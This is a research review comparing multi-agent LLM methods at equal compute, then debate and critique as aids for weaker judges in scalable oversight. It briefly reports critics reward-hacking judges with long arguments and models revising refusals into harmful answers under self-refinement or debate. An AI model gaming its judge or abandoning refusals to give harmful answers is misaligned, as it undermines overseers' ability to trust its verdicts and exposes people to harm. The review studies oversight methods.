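In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared seven reasoning strategies on five question sets, using five models from Mistral-7B to GPT-4. At equal numbers of calls or tokens, self-consistency usually won. Debate fell behind after its opening round, partly because the debaters' answers grew more alike while independent samples stayed varied. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, self-consistency did better when the prompt told the model to plan before answering. Tree-of-Thoughts, which searches through partial solutions and drops the unpromising ones, beat self-consistency by a wide margin on an arithmetic puzzle with GPT-4 but lost to it with GPT-3.5. Each question set had only 100 questions, so the 95% confidence interval around a score can reach 10 points either way, and the pattern across the sets is better evidence than any single difference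 in scores.

Wang and colleagues also worked out when voting helps. Suppose a question has one tempting wrong answer, and the model picks the right answer with probability *p*. As the number of samples grows, the majority becomes almost certainly right if *p* is above one half and almost certainly wrong if *p* is below it. A vote of three is right 65% of the time when *p* is 0.6, but only 35% of the time when *p* is 0.4. More samples did lower accuracy on questions where the most common answer was wrong. A monitor that scores the same case several times has the same limit, because averaging reduces random variation between calls but doesn't correct errors that every call shares.

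*Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, a 2025 blog post from the machine-learning conference ICLR, ran a wider test of five published debate frameworks on nine benchmarks. With GPT-4o-mini, self-consistency beat all five frameworks on five of the seven benchmarks where it has a score. On the other two of those seven, the best framework led by about two points. Self-consistency has no score on the remaining two benchmarks because they require code, which is hard to vote on.

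With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, frameworks beat self-consistency in 6 of 35 framework-benchmark pairings. All six wins were on benchmarks where self-consistency did worse than a single step-by-step answer. In four of the six, the framework also beat the single answer, once by less than a tenth of a point. The frameworks corrected many wrong answers, but several frameworks also changed right answers to wrong ones. Adding agents or rounds did not reliably improve results.

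Mixing models did help in some combinations, but not all. Two copies of Llama 3.1 70B and one of GPT-4o-mini scored 88.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while three Llamas scored 84.2% and three copies of GPT-4o-mini scored 75.0%. A team with one Llama, one GPT-4o-mini and one Claude Haiku scored only 71.9%.

Every debate of this kind contains a baseline that uses less compute, which is a vote among the debaters' opening answers. *PACE* makes this comparison with results from Choi and colleagues, who tested five debaters on 14 pairings of model and benchmark. The vote was right 74.7% of the time, the full debate 71.5% and a single answer 67.0%. The debate beat a single answer by 4.5 points, but the discussion after the opening answers lowered accuracy by about three points and used extra compute.

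*PACE* also gives a formula for the number of independent samples that a debate's tokens would buy:

*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

Here *K* is the number of agents, *T* the number of rounds and *r* the answer's share of the tokens in one sample. The second term accounts for the tokens each agent reads from the other agents' answers in the previous round. Wang and colleagues ran debates with six agents and three rounds, which gives *k* = 18 + 30 = 48 if answers are as long as the prompt (*r* = ½). If the budgets were matched by number of calls instead, self-consistency would get only 18 samples.

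### One agent against five teams

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, set equal limits on thinking tokens. These are the tokens a model writes while it reasons, excluding the prompt and the final answer. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on multi-hop questions from FRAMES and the four-step part of MuSiQue. A multi-hop question requires a chain of facts, such as who directed a film and where that person was born.

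The single agent received the whole budget *B* for one call. The five teams divided it:

| Team | What the agents do | Division of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | A planner lists *k* steps, workers carry them out in order, and an aggregator writes the answer | *B*/*k* for each step |
| Subtask-parallel | A planner lists independent subtasks, and workers solve them side by side | Equal shares for the workers |
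| Parallel roles | Two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic each read the whole question | *B*/4 for each role |
| Debate | Two debaters answer and then criticise each other | Equal shares for the roles |
| Ensemble | Several workers answer independently, and a judge picks one answer | Equal shares for the workers |

Planners and aggregators added little to the budget. The next table shows accuracy averaged over the eight pairings of model and question set. It includes a second version of the single agent, prompted to consider several interpretations of the question before answering.

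| System | 100 tokens | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.290 | 0.390 | 0.418 | 0.421 | 0.427 | 0.426 |
| Single agent, longer-thinking prompt | 0.337 | 0.366 | 0.397 | 0.420 | 0.425 | 0.424 |
| Sequential | 0.364 | 0.376 | 0.379 | 0.389 | 0.386 | 0.387 |
| Subtask-parallel | 0.322 | 0.342 | 0.369 | 0.383 | 0.396 | 0.399 |
| Parallel roles | 0.363 | 0.365 | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.417 | 0.423 |
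| Debate | 0.370 | 0.380 | 0.388 | 0.403 | 0.420 | 0.420 |
| Ensemble | 0.280 | 0.310 | 0.333 | 0.372 | 0.411 | 0.420 |

With a budget of 100 tokens, debate beat the single agent 0.370 to 0.290. At 500 tokens the single agent led 0.390 to 0.380, and it had the highest average at every larger budget. Tran and Kiela set the 100-token result aside on the grounds that no system can reason usefully with so few tokens.

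The results for individual models suggest a further reason for caution. At a budget of 100 tokens, debate led by only 2 points on the two open models but by 14 on the two Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone produced 60% of the average gap, and the budgets for that model were not equal in practice. Google's interface returned counts of more than 300 thinking tokens per question for debate and 84 for the single agent.

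Token use was also unequal under larger budgets, because a limit doesn't force a model to use all its tokens. With a limit of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Qwen3 used 1,462 thinking tokens as a single agent, 4,465 in a debate and 6,230 in an ensemble. Under the rule in *PACE*, a baseline rules out a gain for the team if it does at least as well with no more compute. A gain for the team counts only if the baseline used at least as much compute as the team did. The single agent's win with Qwen3 on MuSiQue is therefore sound, and stronger than the equal limits suggest. Tran and Kiela did not test what the single agent could do with its unused tokens, for instance by answering three times and voting.

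The most reliable comparison is between the single agent and the sequential team, because Tran and Kiela recorded which questions each answered correctly. At 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, with Qwen3, only the single agent was right on 96 of the 1,175 questions and only the team on 60. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the counts were 124 and 72. If the two were equally accurate, splits this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Where only the single agent was right, the team had usually strayed further from the question, and in 23 of the Gemini cases it had written down the right answer but didn't give it as its final answer. Smaller gaps in the table are less reliable, and some of the published confidence intervals don't contain the scores they belong to.

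The gap nearly closed when Tran and Kiela removed the limit on thinking. They ran five versions of Gemini on MuSiQue, and on four of them the single agent outscored the sequential team by 0.003 or less. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the newest, scored 0.491 as a single agent and 0.489 as a team. When scores are this close, the single agent is still the better choice if it costs less.

### Requested and actual thinking

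Researchers can request a thinking budget through the Gemini API, but Google's documentation describes the budget as a guide rather than a hard limit. For each run, Tran and Kiela compared the budget they requested, the number of thinking tokens the API reported, and the length of the thinking text it returned.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash ran as a single agent on MuSiQue, increasing the requested thinking from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens raised the reported token count from 637 to 1,687. The visible text barely grew, from about 354 tokens to about 359. Tran and Kiela suspect that the API counts reasoning it doesn't show. If so, the reported count may be closer to the real computation than the visible text is.

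Teams partly avoid this plateau because they make several calls. At a requested 1,000 tokens on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the sequential team returned about 693 tokens of visible thinking and the single agent about 390. Requesting the same number of tokens for both can therefore favour the team. The longer-thinking prompt was meant to correct for this. On Gemini 2.5 Flash with a limit of 10,000 tokens, it raised the single agent's MuSiQue score from 0.338 to 0.369 and its reported thinking from 1,687 to 3,000 tokens. With Qwen3 the same prompt mostly lowered accuracy, so each model needs its own tuning.

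Tran and Kiela based their main comparison on requested token budgets, the only figure a researcher controls directly. But an operator pays for the tokens a system uses, so a test of a safety pipeline should compare systems at equal billed tokens.

### The data-processing argument

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can read (including its own earlier reasoning), and *M* the messages that agents in a team pass on. The argument has three steps:

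1. The team computes *M* from *C*. Anyone who already knows *C* therefore learns nothing more about *Y* from *M*.
2. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, then gives *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*). The mutual information *I* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.
3. Take the best possible rule for guessing *Y* from *M*. An agent that holds *C* can compute *M* itself and apply the same rule, with the same error rate. So the lowest error achievable from *C* is no higher than the lowest error achievable from *M*.

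The proof is valid, but it concerns an ideal reader of *C* and doesn't include the token budget. In step 3, the single agent reruns the whole team's computation without counting the tokens this uses. By the same reasoning, thinking would be useless. A model's thinking text comes from the question and the model's fixed weights, so it adds no information about the answer, and an ideal reader could answer at once. Yet in Tran and Kiela's results, raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 tokens raised the single agent's score from 0.290 to 0.418. Real models benefit from computation as well as information, and a team is one way to organise computation. *PACE* also concludes that the theorem doesn't settle whether debate or self-consistency does better at equal tokens, so someone has to measure it.

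The theorem also applies only loosely to the experiment. The aggregators in Tran and Kiela's teams read the original question along with the messages. For ideal agents, the question already contains all the available information, so the theorem predicts a tie. The gap they measured must come from how well real models use what they read.

Tran and Kiela state the assumption of perfect context use and test what happens when it fails. They let Qwen3 think for up to 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue questions, corrupted the thinking text and asked for the answer. With 30% of the text replaced at random, the single agent scored 0.243 and the sequential team scored 0.217. With 70% replaced, the team scored higher, 0.225 to 0.200. Masking 70% of the words also put the team ahead, but by less. Deleting words or inserting irrelevant sentences did not clearly reverse the ranking.

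A model can become worse at using its context over a long task, even without deliberate corruption. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model a task as a chain of steps in which the chance of failure rises with the amount of text the agent has accumulated. Passing the work to a fresh agent resets the context but loses some information. They measure both effects as −log(1 − failure probability), so that the values for successive steps can be added. Splitting the work is worthwhile when it reduces this total by more than the handovers add to it.

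Anchan and Sen's running example is a ledger with 400 new tokens per entry. Each step costs 0.002 plus 0.000005 per token in context, and each handover costs 0.02. If every agent handles one entry and passes on a 300-token summary, splitting the work among agents beats using a single agent from 22 entries on. Anchan and Sen then measured the two costs for a real model, gpt-oss-20b, on a ledger task and predicted a crossover at 10 steps. The split system did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within 9 percentage points of the prediction. They ran nothing shorter than 20 steps, so the predicted crossover point is untested. For monitors that read long agent transcripts, splitting the transcript may be worth the extra calls.

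The data-processing argument doesn't apply when a component adds information that isn't in *C*. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) proves a similar limit for agents that only process one another's outputs, and it includes this exception. If *O* is what the agents have written, *E* is the evidence and *A* is a new input with direct access to *E*, then *I*(*E*; (*O*, *A*)) ≥ *I*(*E*; *O*), and the inequality is strict whenever *A* contains information about *E* that *O* lacks. Running the code under discussion provides such an input. A model with different training can also add information because its weights reflect other data, which may be why mixed teams sometimes did better in the tests by ICLR Blogposts.

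New information is necessary for this kind of gain but not sufficient, since the agents must also share and use it. *PACE* includes a test in which each debater saw a different part of the evidence. The debate scored higher than a pool of single samples, which had a lower budget, but it scored below a placebo with mismatched messages and below the 25% expected from random guessing.

### Why some teams still win

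In a paper for the 2026 ACL student workshop, Wunderlich and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Tran and Kiela. On hard multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, with comparable compute, mixture-of-agents scored 2.7 points higher than self-consistency, and debate scored 1.3 points higher.

With a sample of 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Each score is also the best of several configurations, and mixture-of-agents has two settings to vary and self-consistency has one. However, a small mixture-of-agents setup scored 70.1% with only four generations, while self-consistency scored 68.7% with ten samples. Mixture-of-agents' lead is probably real, but debate's 1.3-point difference could easily be noise.

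*PACE* audits nine studies, and in all of them except Wunderlich and colleagues' study, teams score lower on average than sampled or budget-matched baselines. The average difference is −4.2 points. Teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but their lead disappeared against a sampled baseline in 53 of those.

Part of the disagreement comes from the tasks. Tran and Kiela's questions depend on recalling facts, and if no copy of the model remembers a fact, discussion among the copies is unlikely to produce it. In a multiple-choice exam, a model may recognise a sound argument that it failed to find itself. How good the agents are to begin with matters too. *PACE* models a round of discussion with two constant probabilities: *a*, that a wrong agent becomes right, and *b*, that a right agent becomes wrong. If a share *p* of agents is right beforehand, the round changes that share by

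(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*

which is negative whenever *p* is above *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, the threshold is 0.75. One round lifts agents that are right 60% of the time to 66%, and it drags agents that are right 90% of the time down to 84%. Real agents are more likely to switch when more of their peers disagree, so constant probabilities are a simplification.

*Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) does report the pattern in maths tests that allowed every method up to 16 generations. With the open models, self-consistency generally did best on MATH500, a set of mixed difficulty. On the much harder AIME competition problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 8.9% with self-consistency and 11.1% with debate among four agents. The stronger GPT-4o scored 16.7% with self-consistency and at most 13.3% with debate. The AIME set has only 60 problems,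 though, so a two-point difference is little more than one problem.

The two papers also set their budgets differently. Tran and Kiela divide a fixed amount of thinking among the debaters, so each gets less than the single agent. Wunderlich and colleagues let every agent write a complete answer and go well past the budget at which self-consistency levels off, so any method that keeps improving will overtake it. For budgets up to three times that of a single answer, they recommend self-consistency. Tran and Kiela's single agent also levels off, and by 10,000 tokens its lead over debate has shrunk to 0.6 points.

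The way compute is measured may explain some of the remaining difference. *PACE* also tested debate on MMLU-Pro and found it 1.5 points below self-consistency at equal total tokens. Wunderlich and colleagues matched estimated running time instead. Models read text much faster than they write it, so a debate, which involves a lot of reading, counts as less compute when measured in seconds than in tokens.

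### Dividing a budget among components

A team can also lose because its designers split the budget badly. Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, studied a system in which Claude Sonnet 4 proposes a program, a test suite runs it, and the same model, now as reviewer, turns the failures into a list of defects for the next attempt. They kept the total at 10,000 tokens and changed only the shares:

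| Proposer | Execution | Reviewer | Tasks solved (of 15) | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 14 (93.3%) | 3,101 |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 14 (93.3%) | 2,697 |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 12 (80.0%) | 4,025 |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 12 (80.0%) | 4,388 |
| 33% | 34% | 33% | 10 (66.7%) | 4,845 |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 6 (40.0%) | 7,485 |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 2 (13.3%) | 8,771 |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 1 (6.7%) | 9,383 |
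| 10% | 10% | 80% | 1 (6.7%) | 9,383 |

With only 15 tasks, each worth 6.7 points, the difference between 14 and 12 could be chance, but the difference between 14 and 1 is too large for that. The likely cause is that the shares limit the length of each call. A 10% share leaves the proposer 1,000 tokens, while a one-shot solution to these tasks took about 1,400 on average, so most programs probably broke off before the end, which review could not fix. The worst divisions also used the most tokens, because the system kept trying until its budget ran out.

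An experimenter who tested only the equal split would have scored this design at 67%. In a separate comparison on the same 15 tasks with 20,000 tokens, the proposer–reviewer system solved every task, while repeated sampling solved 86.7%, even with the test suite picking the best sample. Tuning a pipeline should therefore include trying several ways to divide its budget.

The 20,000-token comparison also works as an equal-budget ablation of the separate reviewer. A single agent that read the failing tests itself solved 97.8% of the tasks, which is within noise of the full system's score. Most of the advantage over repeated sampling therefore came from feeding test results back into the next attempt. The reviewer instead cut output tokens by about 28%. At 1,000 tokens, repeated sampling did better than the proposer–reviewer system, solving 80.0% of the tasks compared with 62.2%.

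Other experiments also favour spending on the component that produces the candidates. In Wang and colleagues' tests of Tree-of-Thoughts on 100 puzzles, GPT-4 as both proposer and evaluator solved 76% for $159.87. Using GPT-3.5 as the evaluator reduced the cost to $33.53 and the success rate only to 72%, while using GPT-3.5 as the proposer reduced the success rate to 38%. Wunderlich and colleagues replaced parts of their largest mixture-of-agents with an 8-billion-parameter model. A small aggregator lowered the score from 71.4% to 69.6%, and small proposers lowered it to 52.9%. In a monitoring pipeline, the closest equivalent is probably the component that reads the case first, because a judge can't weigh evidence that no earlier component has extracted.

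### From reasoning to safety

The accounting methods from these studies apply directly to safety pipelines, but the sizes of the gains do not. The data-processing argument is most relevant to critics and debaters that are copies of one model and read the same text. Many other safety components add information, such as a classifier trained on labelled attacks or a human reviewer with outside knowledge. Results about teams of identical agents are weak evidence about these components.

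The reasoning results give more reason to doubt a critic that uses the same model as the monitor. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check answers to grade-school maths problems, it recognised only 16% of the wrong ones, and on HotpotQA it recognised 3%. A critic from another model family, or one that can look up facts, may do much better.

Yang and colleagues are among the few who ran the same methods on both kinds of task. In their safety experiments, models responded to harmful prompts with no safety instructions, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response was harmful. With Qwen2.5-3B, self-refinement raised the attack success rate as the number of generations grew. The model would first refuse, then revise its refusal into a helpful and harmful answer. Debate among identical copies also raised the rate, but by less. In two cases, the attack succeeded even though every copy of the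 3B model had refused in the first round. Of the Qwen models from 1.5B to 14B, only the 14B model was safer with debate than with a single answer.

Mixed teams gave the opposite result. When Yang and colleagues combined models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, the attack success rate usually fell over the rounds towards that of the safest member, and in one pairing it fell below that. On maths, the same kind of mixed team had scored below the best model. An operator who chose a design by its maths results would have picked identical copies, which were the worse option for safety.

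The safety comparison omits self-consistency, the most important baseline for an equal-budget test. Yang and colleagues left it out because free-form answers have no obvious majority. But an experimenter can label each of 16 independent answers as a refusal or not, and have the system refuse when most of them are refusals. Apart from the labelling, this rule uses about as much compute as the debate, and it needs no discussion. Both the rule and the mixed teams would also need to be tested on harmless prompts.

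## Experiments on debate and other aids to a weaker judge

Sometimes a weaker judge has to decide whether a stronger model's answer is right. The judge may be a person without the relevant expertise, or a smaller model that the developer trusts more than the stronger one. Scalable oversight is the search for procedures that help such a judge. The judge's verdicts often serve as rewards in training, so approving wrong answers reinforces flawed work in the stronger model.

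### From the bare answer to full debate

At a minimum, the judge sees the question and the stronger model's answer. In consultancy, the stronger model also argues for its answer. A critic can instead check the answer once and give a verdict with reasons. In a full debate, the critic and the defender then exchange further speeches. The table gives the number of model calls for one verdict when there are two rounds of speeches, including the call that produces the answer and the judge's call.

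| Procedure | What the judge sees | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | The question and the answer | 2 |
| Consultancy | The answer and two speeches defending it | 4 |
| One critique | The answer and the critic's opening verdict | 3 |
| Full debate | The answer, the critic's opening verdict and two speeches from each side | 7 |

In direct answering, the judge answers the question in one call, without the stronger model. Any form of assistance should at least beat this.

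### An early comparison with direct answering

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy and direct answering on nine sets of two-option questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of equal or lower strength judged. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. But the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and Kenton and colleagues note that this makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat.

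Debate had mixed results against direct answering. When only the debaters could read the article a question was about, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. The judges did better still when they could read the article themselves, which takes a single call. In text tasks where judge and debaters had the same information, such as maths and logic, GPT-3.5 did better with debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B did worse with debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

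Debate used far more model calls than direct answering. Each debate had three rounds and two debaters, and each speech was the best of four drafts, chosen by a further call, which makes 30 calls before the verdict. In several cases, direct answering did about as well with about a thirtieth of the calls. Where debate did better, as with GPT-3.5, a vote among 31 direct answers might also have beaten a single direct answer, but the study has no such baseline.

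Most of those 31 calls may have been unnecessary. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy, and using single drafts instead of the best of four caused no substantial loss. If this remains true when both changes are made together, two speeches and a verdict would be about as accurate as the full procedure.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the stronger model argued for the answer it would have chosen, which is closer to real oversight. In consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often and right ones slightly more often.

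### Five pairings of a stronger model and a judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) built on this result in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their version of debate, the stronger model writes an answer, and a critic (a second copy of the same model) may agree or disagree with it. Neither copy has to argue against its own assessment, so consultancy is a fairer baseline than in the 2024 study. The judge then labels the answer correct or incorrect. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems, with hidden tests to determine whether each answer was correct, and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

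The judges' score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 score for recognising correct answers and the F1 score for recognising wrong ones. Most of the answers were correct, so a judge that approved everything could have respectable accuracy but would have a poor macro-F1.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal on the same work, lists the scores for each procedure. The last column of the table shows what the critics would have scored as judges, calculated from the paper's counts of their right and wrong verdicts.

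| Stronger model / judge | Task | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate | Critic alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.73 |
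| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 | 0.74 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on the first three pairings, but the gain on the first pairing was 7 points with a simpler judge prompt. On the last two pairings, the differences were +1.4 and −0.2 points, and the test was sensitive enough to make a true gain above 3 to 5 points unlikely.

The gain came mostly from judges approving fewer wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly approved 13.3% of all cases when it saw only the answer, 18.3% after consultancy and 8.3% after a debate. Consultancy did cut wrongful rejections, from 10.8% to 0.8%. Hearing only one side makes a judge more likely to approve an answer, whether it is right or wrong.

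### What the rebuttals add

On the three pairings where debate helped, full debate and a single critique were statistically indistinguishable. The judge gave the same verdict under both procedures in 94% to 99% of cases. But the costs per case, leaving out the cost of producing the answer, were quite different:

| Stronger model / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
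| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | $0.016 | $0.035 | $0.021 | $0.059 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | $0.06 | $0.22 | $0.13 | $0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | $0.43 | $1.48 | $0.76 | $1.55 |

Full debate uses two to four times the budget of one critique. Removing the rebuttals causes no measurable loss, so they fail even the removal ablation.

The critique itself cost less than consultancy on all three pairings and scored 13 to 15 points higher, so extra spending can't explain its lead.

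These results concern verdicts on finished answers. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, where the debaters learn from the verdicts, but training also teaches them to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts serve as rewards. In its preliminary runs without limits on the critique, the critic soon dominated by writing long arguments, which the judge favoured. Debate training also costs more than the standard method, so it would need its own equal-budget test.

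### When a critique helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks what the critic says instead of merely summarising it.

The scores fit the condition about the critic's ability. In the three pairings that gained, the critic alone scored 12 to 20 points above the judge that saw only the answer. In the other two, the gpt-oss critic scored about six points below its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was level with its judge. It's not enough for a model to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since that was true in all five pairings.

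Elasky and colleagues tested the condition about checking by having Claude Opus read the judges' reasoning and note whether they had done any checking of their own. On the pairings that gained, the judges checked for themselves in at least 91% of their correct verdicts when a critic was present. For the gpt-oss judge, the share fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in full debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%.

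Two transcripts show the difference. In one, the critic argued that a program accepted totals too small for any valid tree. The Qwen3.5-35B judge worked out the true minimum itself and built a new test case that the program failed. In the other, the critic pointed out that a program failed when the input was zero. The gpt-oss judge replied, incorrectly, that the program had a special rule for zero, and approved the answer with 99% confidence.

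Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are few. They also arrived at the conditions after seeing which pairings gained. Both conditions held on three pairings and neither held on the other two, so the data can't show whether debate needs both or only one. No human checked the coding of the judges' reasoning.

The last column of the score table shows that wherever debate helped, the judge with a critique scored within about two points of the critic alone, so the judge added almost nothing to the critic's verdict. In the forum post, Elasky and colleagues report that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of that drop must come from the questions, since the ones that fool a critic are probably harder. Even so, Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly accepts the critic's verdict without checking it,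 which fits poorly with the high rates of checking the paper reports.

An operator who cares only about accuracy could therefore use the stronger model's verdict and drop the weaker judge. The reason to keep the judge is that the stronger model may not be trustworthy. But the critics in these experiments were free to say what they believed, so the results don't show how the judge would perform against a critic trying to mislead it.

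A very weak judge may do better with a kind of help other than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average and lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The paper's explanation is that a weak judge can follow a resolved disagreement more easily than it can judge a debate.

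### The control with two consultants

Elasky and colleagues also tested whether debate wins only because it uses more compute. They added a second consultant, which writes and defends its own answer without seeing the first consultant's work. This control uses six model calls before the judge begins (two answers and four speeches), the same number as full debate. They say it matches the compute used to generate answers, but their cost tables omit it, so it's unclear how closely the token counts match.

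The main text reports differences of +0.021 (*p* = 0.24) for the larger Qwen pairing and −0.056 (*p* = 0.003) for the smaller one, as evidence that doubling the compute doesn't close the gap to debate. A reader could easily take these figures for debate's lead over two consultants. The appendix shows that they are the score with two consultants minus the score with one:

| Stronger model / judge | One consultant | Two consultants | Difference |
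|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.695 | 0.717 | +0.021 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.694 | 0.638 | −0.056 |

The conclusion still holds for the larger pairing, because debate's 0.833 is about 12 points above 0.717. The drop on the smaller pairing shows that a second consultant did harm, but it can't identify the source of debate's gain, because debate had no lead over consultancy there.

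The control also uses its extra calls to grade more answers. Each consultant's answer gets its own verdict, so adding a second consultant doubles the number of answers to grade but leaves the number of calls per verdict about the same. A baseline with a real chance of matching debate would use those calls on the same answer, for instance by asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote. Elasky and colleagues call the control preliminary and ran it only on code, so the logic tasks, where two of the three gains occurred, had no matched control.

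The cost figures partly fill this gap. On the larger Qwen pairing, a verdict costs 1.6 cents and a critique adds half a cent, which is too little to pay for a second verdict. On the logic tasks, a verdict with a critique costs about as much as two verdicts without one, and two yes-or-no verdicts that disagree don't produce a majority. Repeated judging is therefore unlikely to match a single critique at the same cost. It remains a serious alternative to full debate, which costs as much as three to eight verdicts.

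Another use of the money is a better judge. Elasky and colleagues repeated the judging on the larger Qwen pairing with the 122B model as judge, and also with a simpler prompt:

| Judge | Prompt | Answer only | One critique | Debate's lead over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.661 | 0.846 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.746 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.801 | 0.847 | 3.3 points |
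| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.788 | 0.846 | 1.9 points |

The score with a critique hardly changed, so nearly all the change came from the baseline. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the answer's author and to construct its own check, which led the smaller judge to reject correct answers. About half of the 14-point gain on this pairing was due to the original prompt lowering the baseline score. The simpler prompt lowered all of the gpt-oss judge's scores, so it isn't better for every model.

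With the original prompt, the 122B judge reading only the answer scored 0.801, and the 35B judge with a critique scored 4.5 points higher, at 0.846. This is the study's closest comparison to an equal-budget one, because each procedure uses the larger model once to examine the answer. The 1.9-point difference in the last row could be due to chance.

### The choice of measure and baseline

A commenter on the forum post objected that macro-F1 could favour debate even if debate didn't help the judge tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Suppose half the answers are correct. A judge that approves half of them at random gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that approves 90% at random gets about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges approve more answers, so it might score lower for that reason alone.

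In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for the larger Qwen pairing on code. The judge approved 79.0% of answers after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Judges guessing at random with those approval rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, whereas the actual difference was 14 points. They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, the share of correct answers approved minus the share of wrong answers approved. A guessing judge scores zero whatever its approval rate. Debate's advantage remained significant in every case where they had claimed one.

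The reply answers the objection, but the apparent size of the gain still depends on the measure. In plain accuracy, debate's lead on that pairing was 7.6 points, about half its lead in macro-F1. An operator should use whichever measure reflects how much harm each type of error does. The commenter also called the procedure a scaffolded grader rather than a true debate, since the critic may agree, and Elasky and colleagues accept that it isn't adversarial.

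The forum post adds three pairings on maths problems, and here the baseline matters more than the measure:

| Stronger model / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

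Elasky and colleagues count the first two pairings as successes because debate beat consultancy. But on all three pairings, consultancy did worse than showing the judge only the answer, and it used more compute. Compared with showing only the answer, debate's gain falls from 15.5 points to 4.9 on the larger Qwen pairing and disappears on gpt-oss, so only the larger Qwen pairing counts as a success in maths.

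### Human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose which of two statements about a scientific or technological development was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Among 92 participants, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Another 80 participants questioned a single consultant, who had to defend an assigned statement. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

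The improvement within the debate group is fairly convincing, but the comparison with consultancy is weaker. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The final scores differ by about nine points, and with groups of this size the 95% confidence interval is roughly −6 to +24 points.

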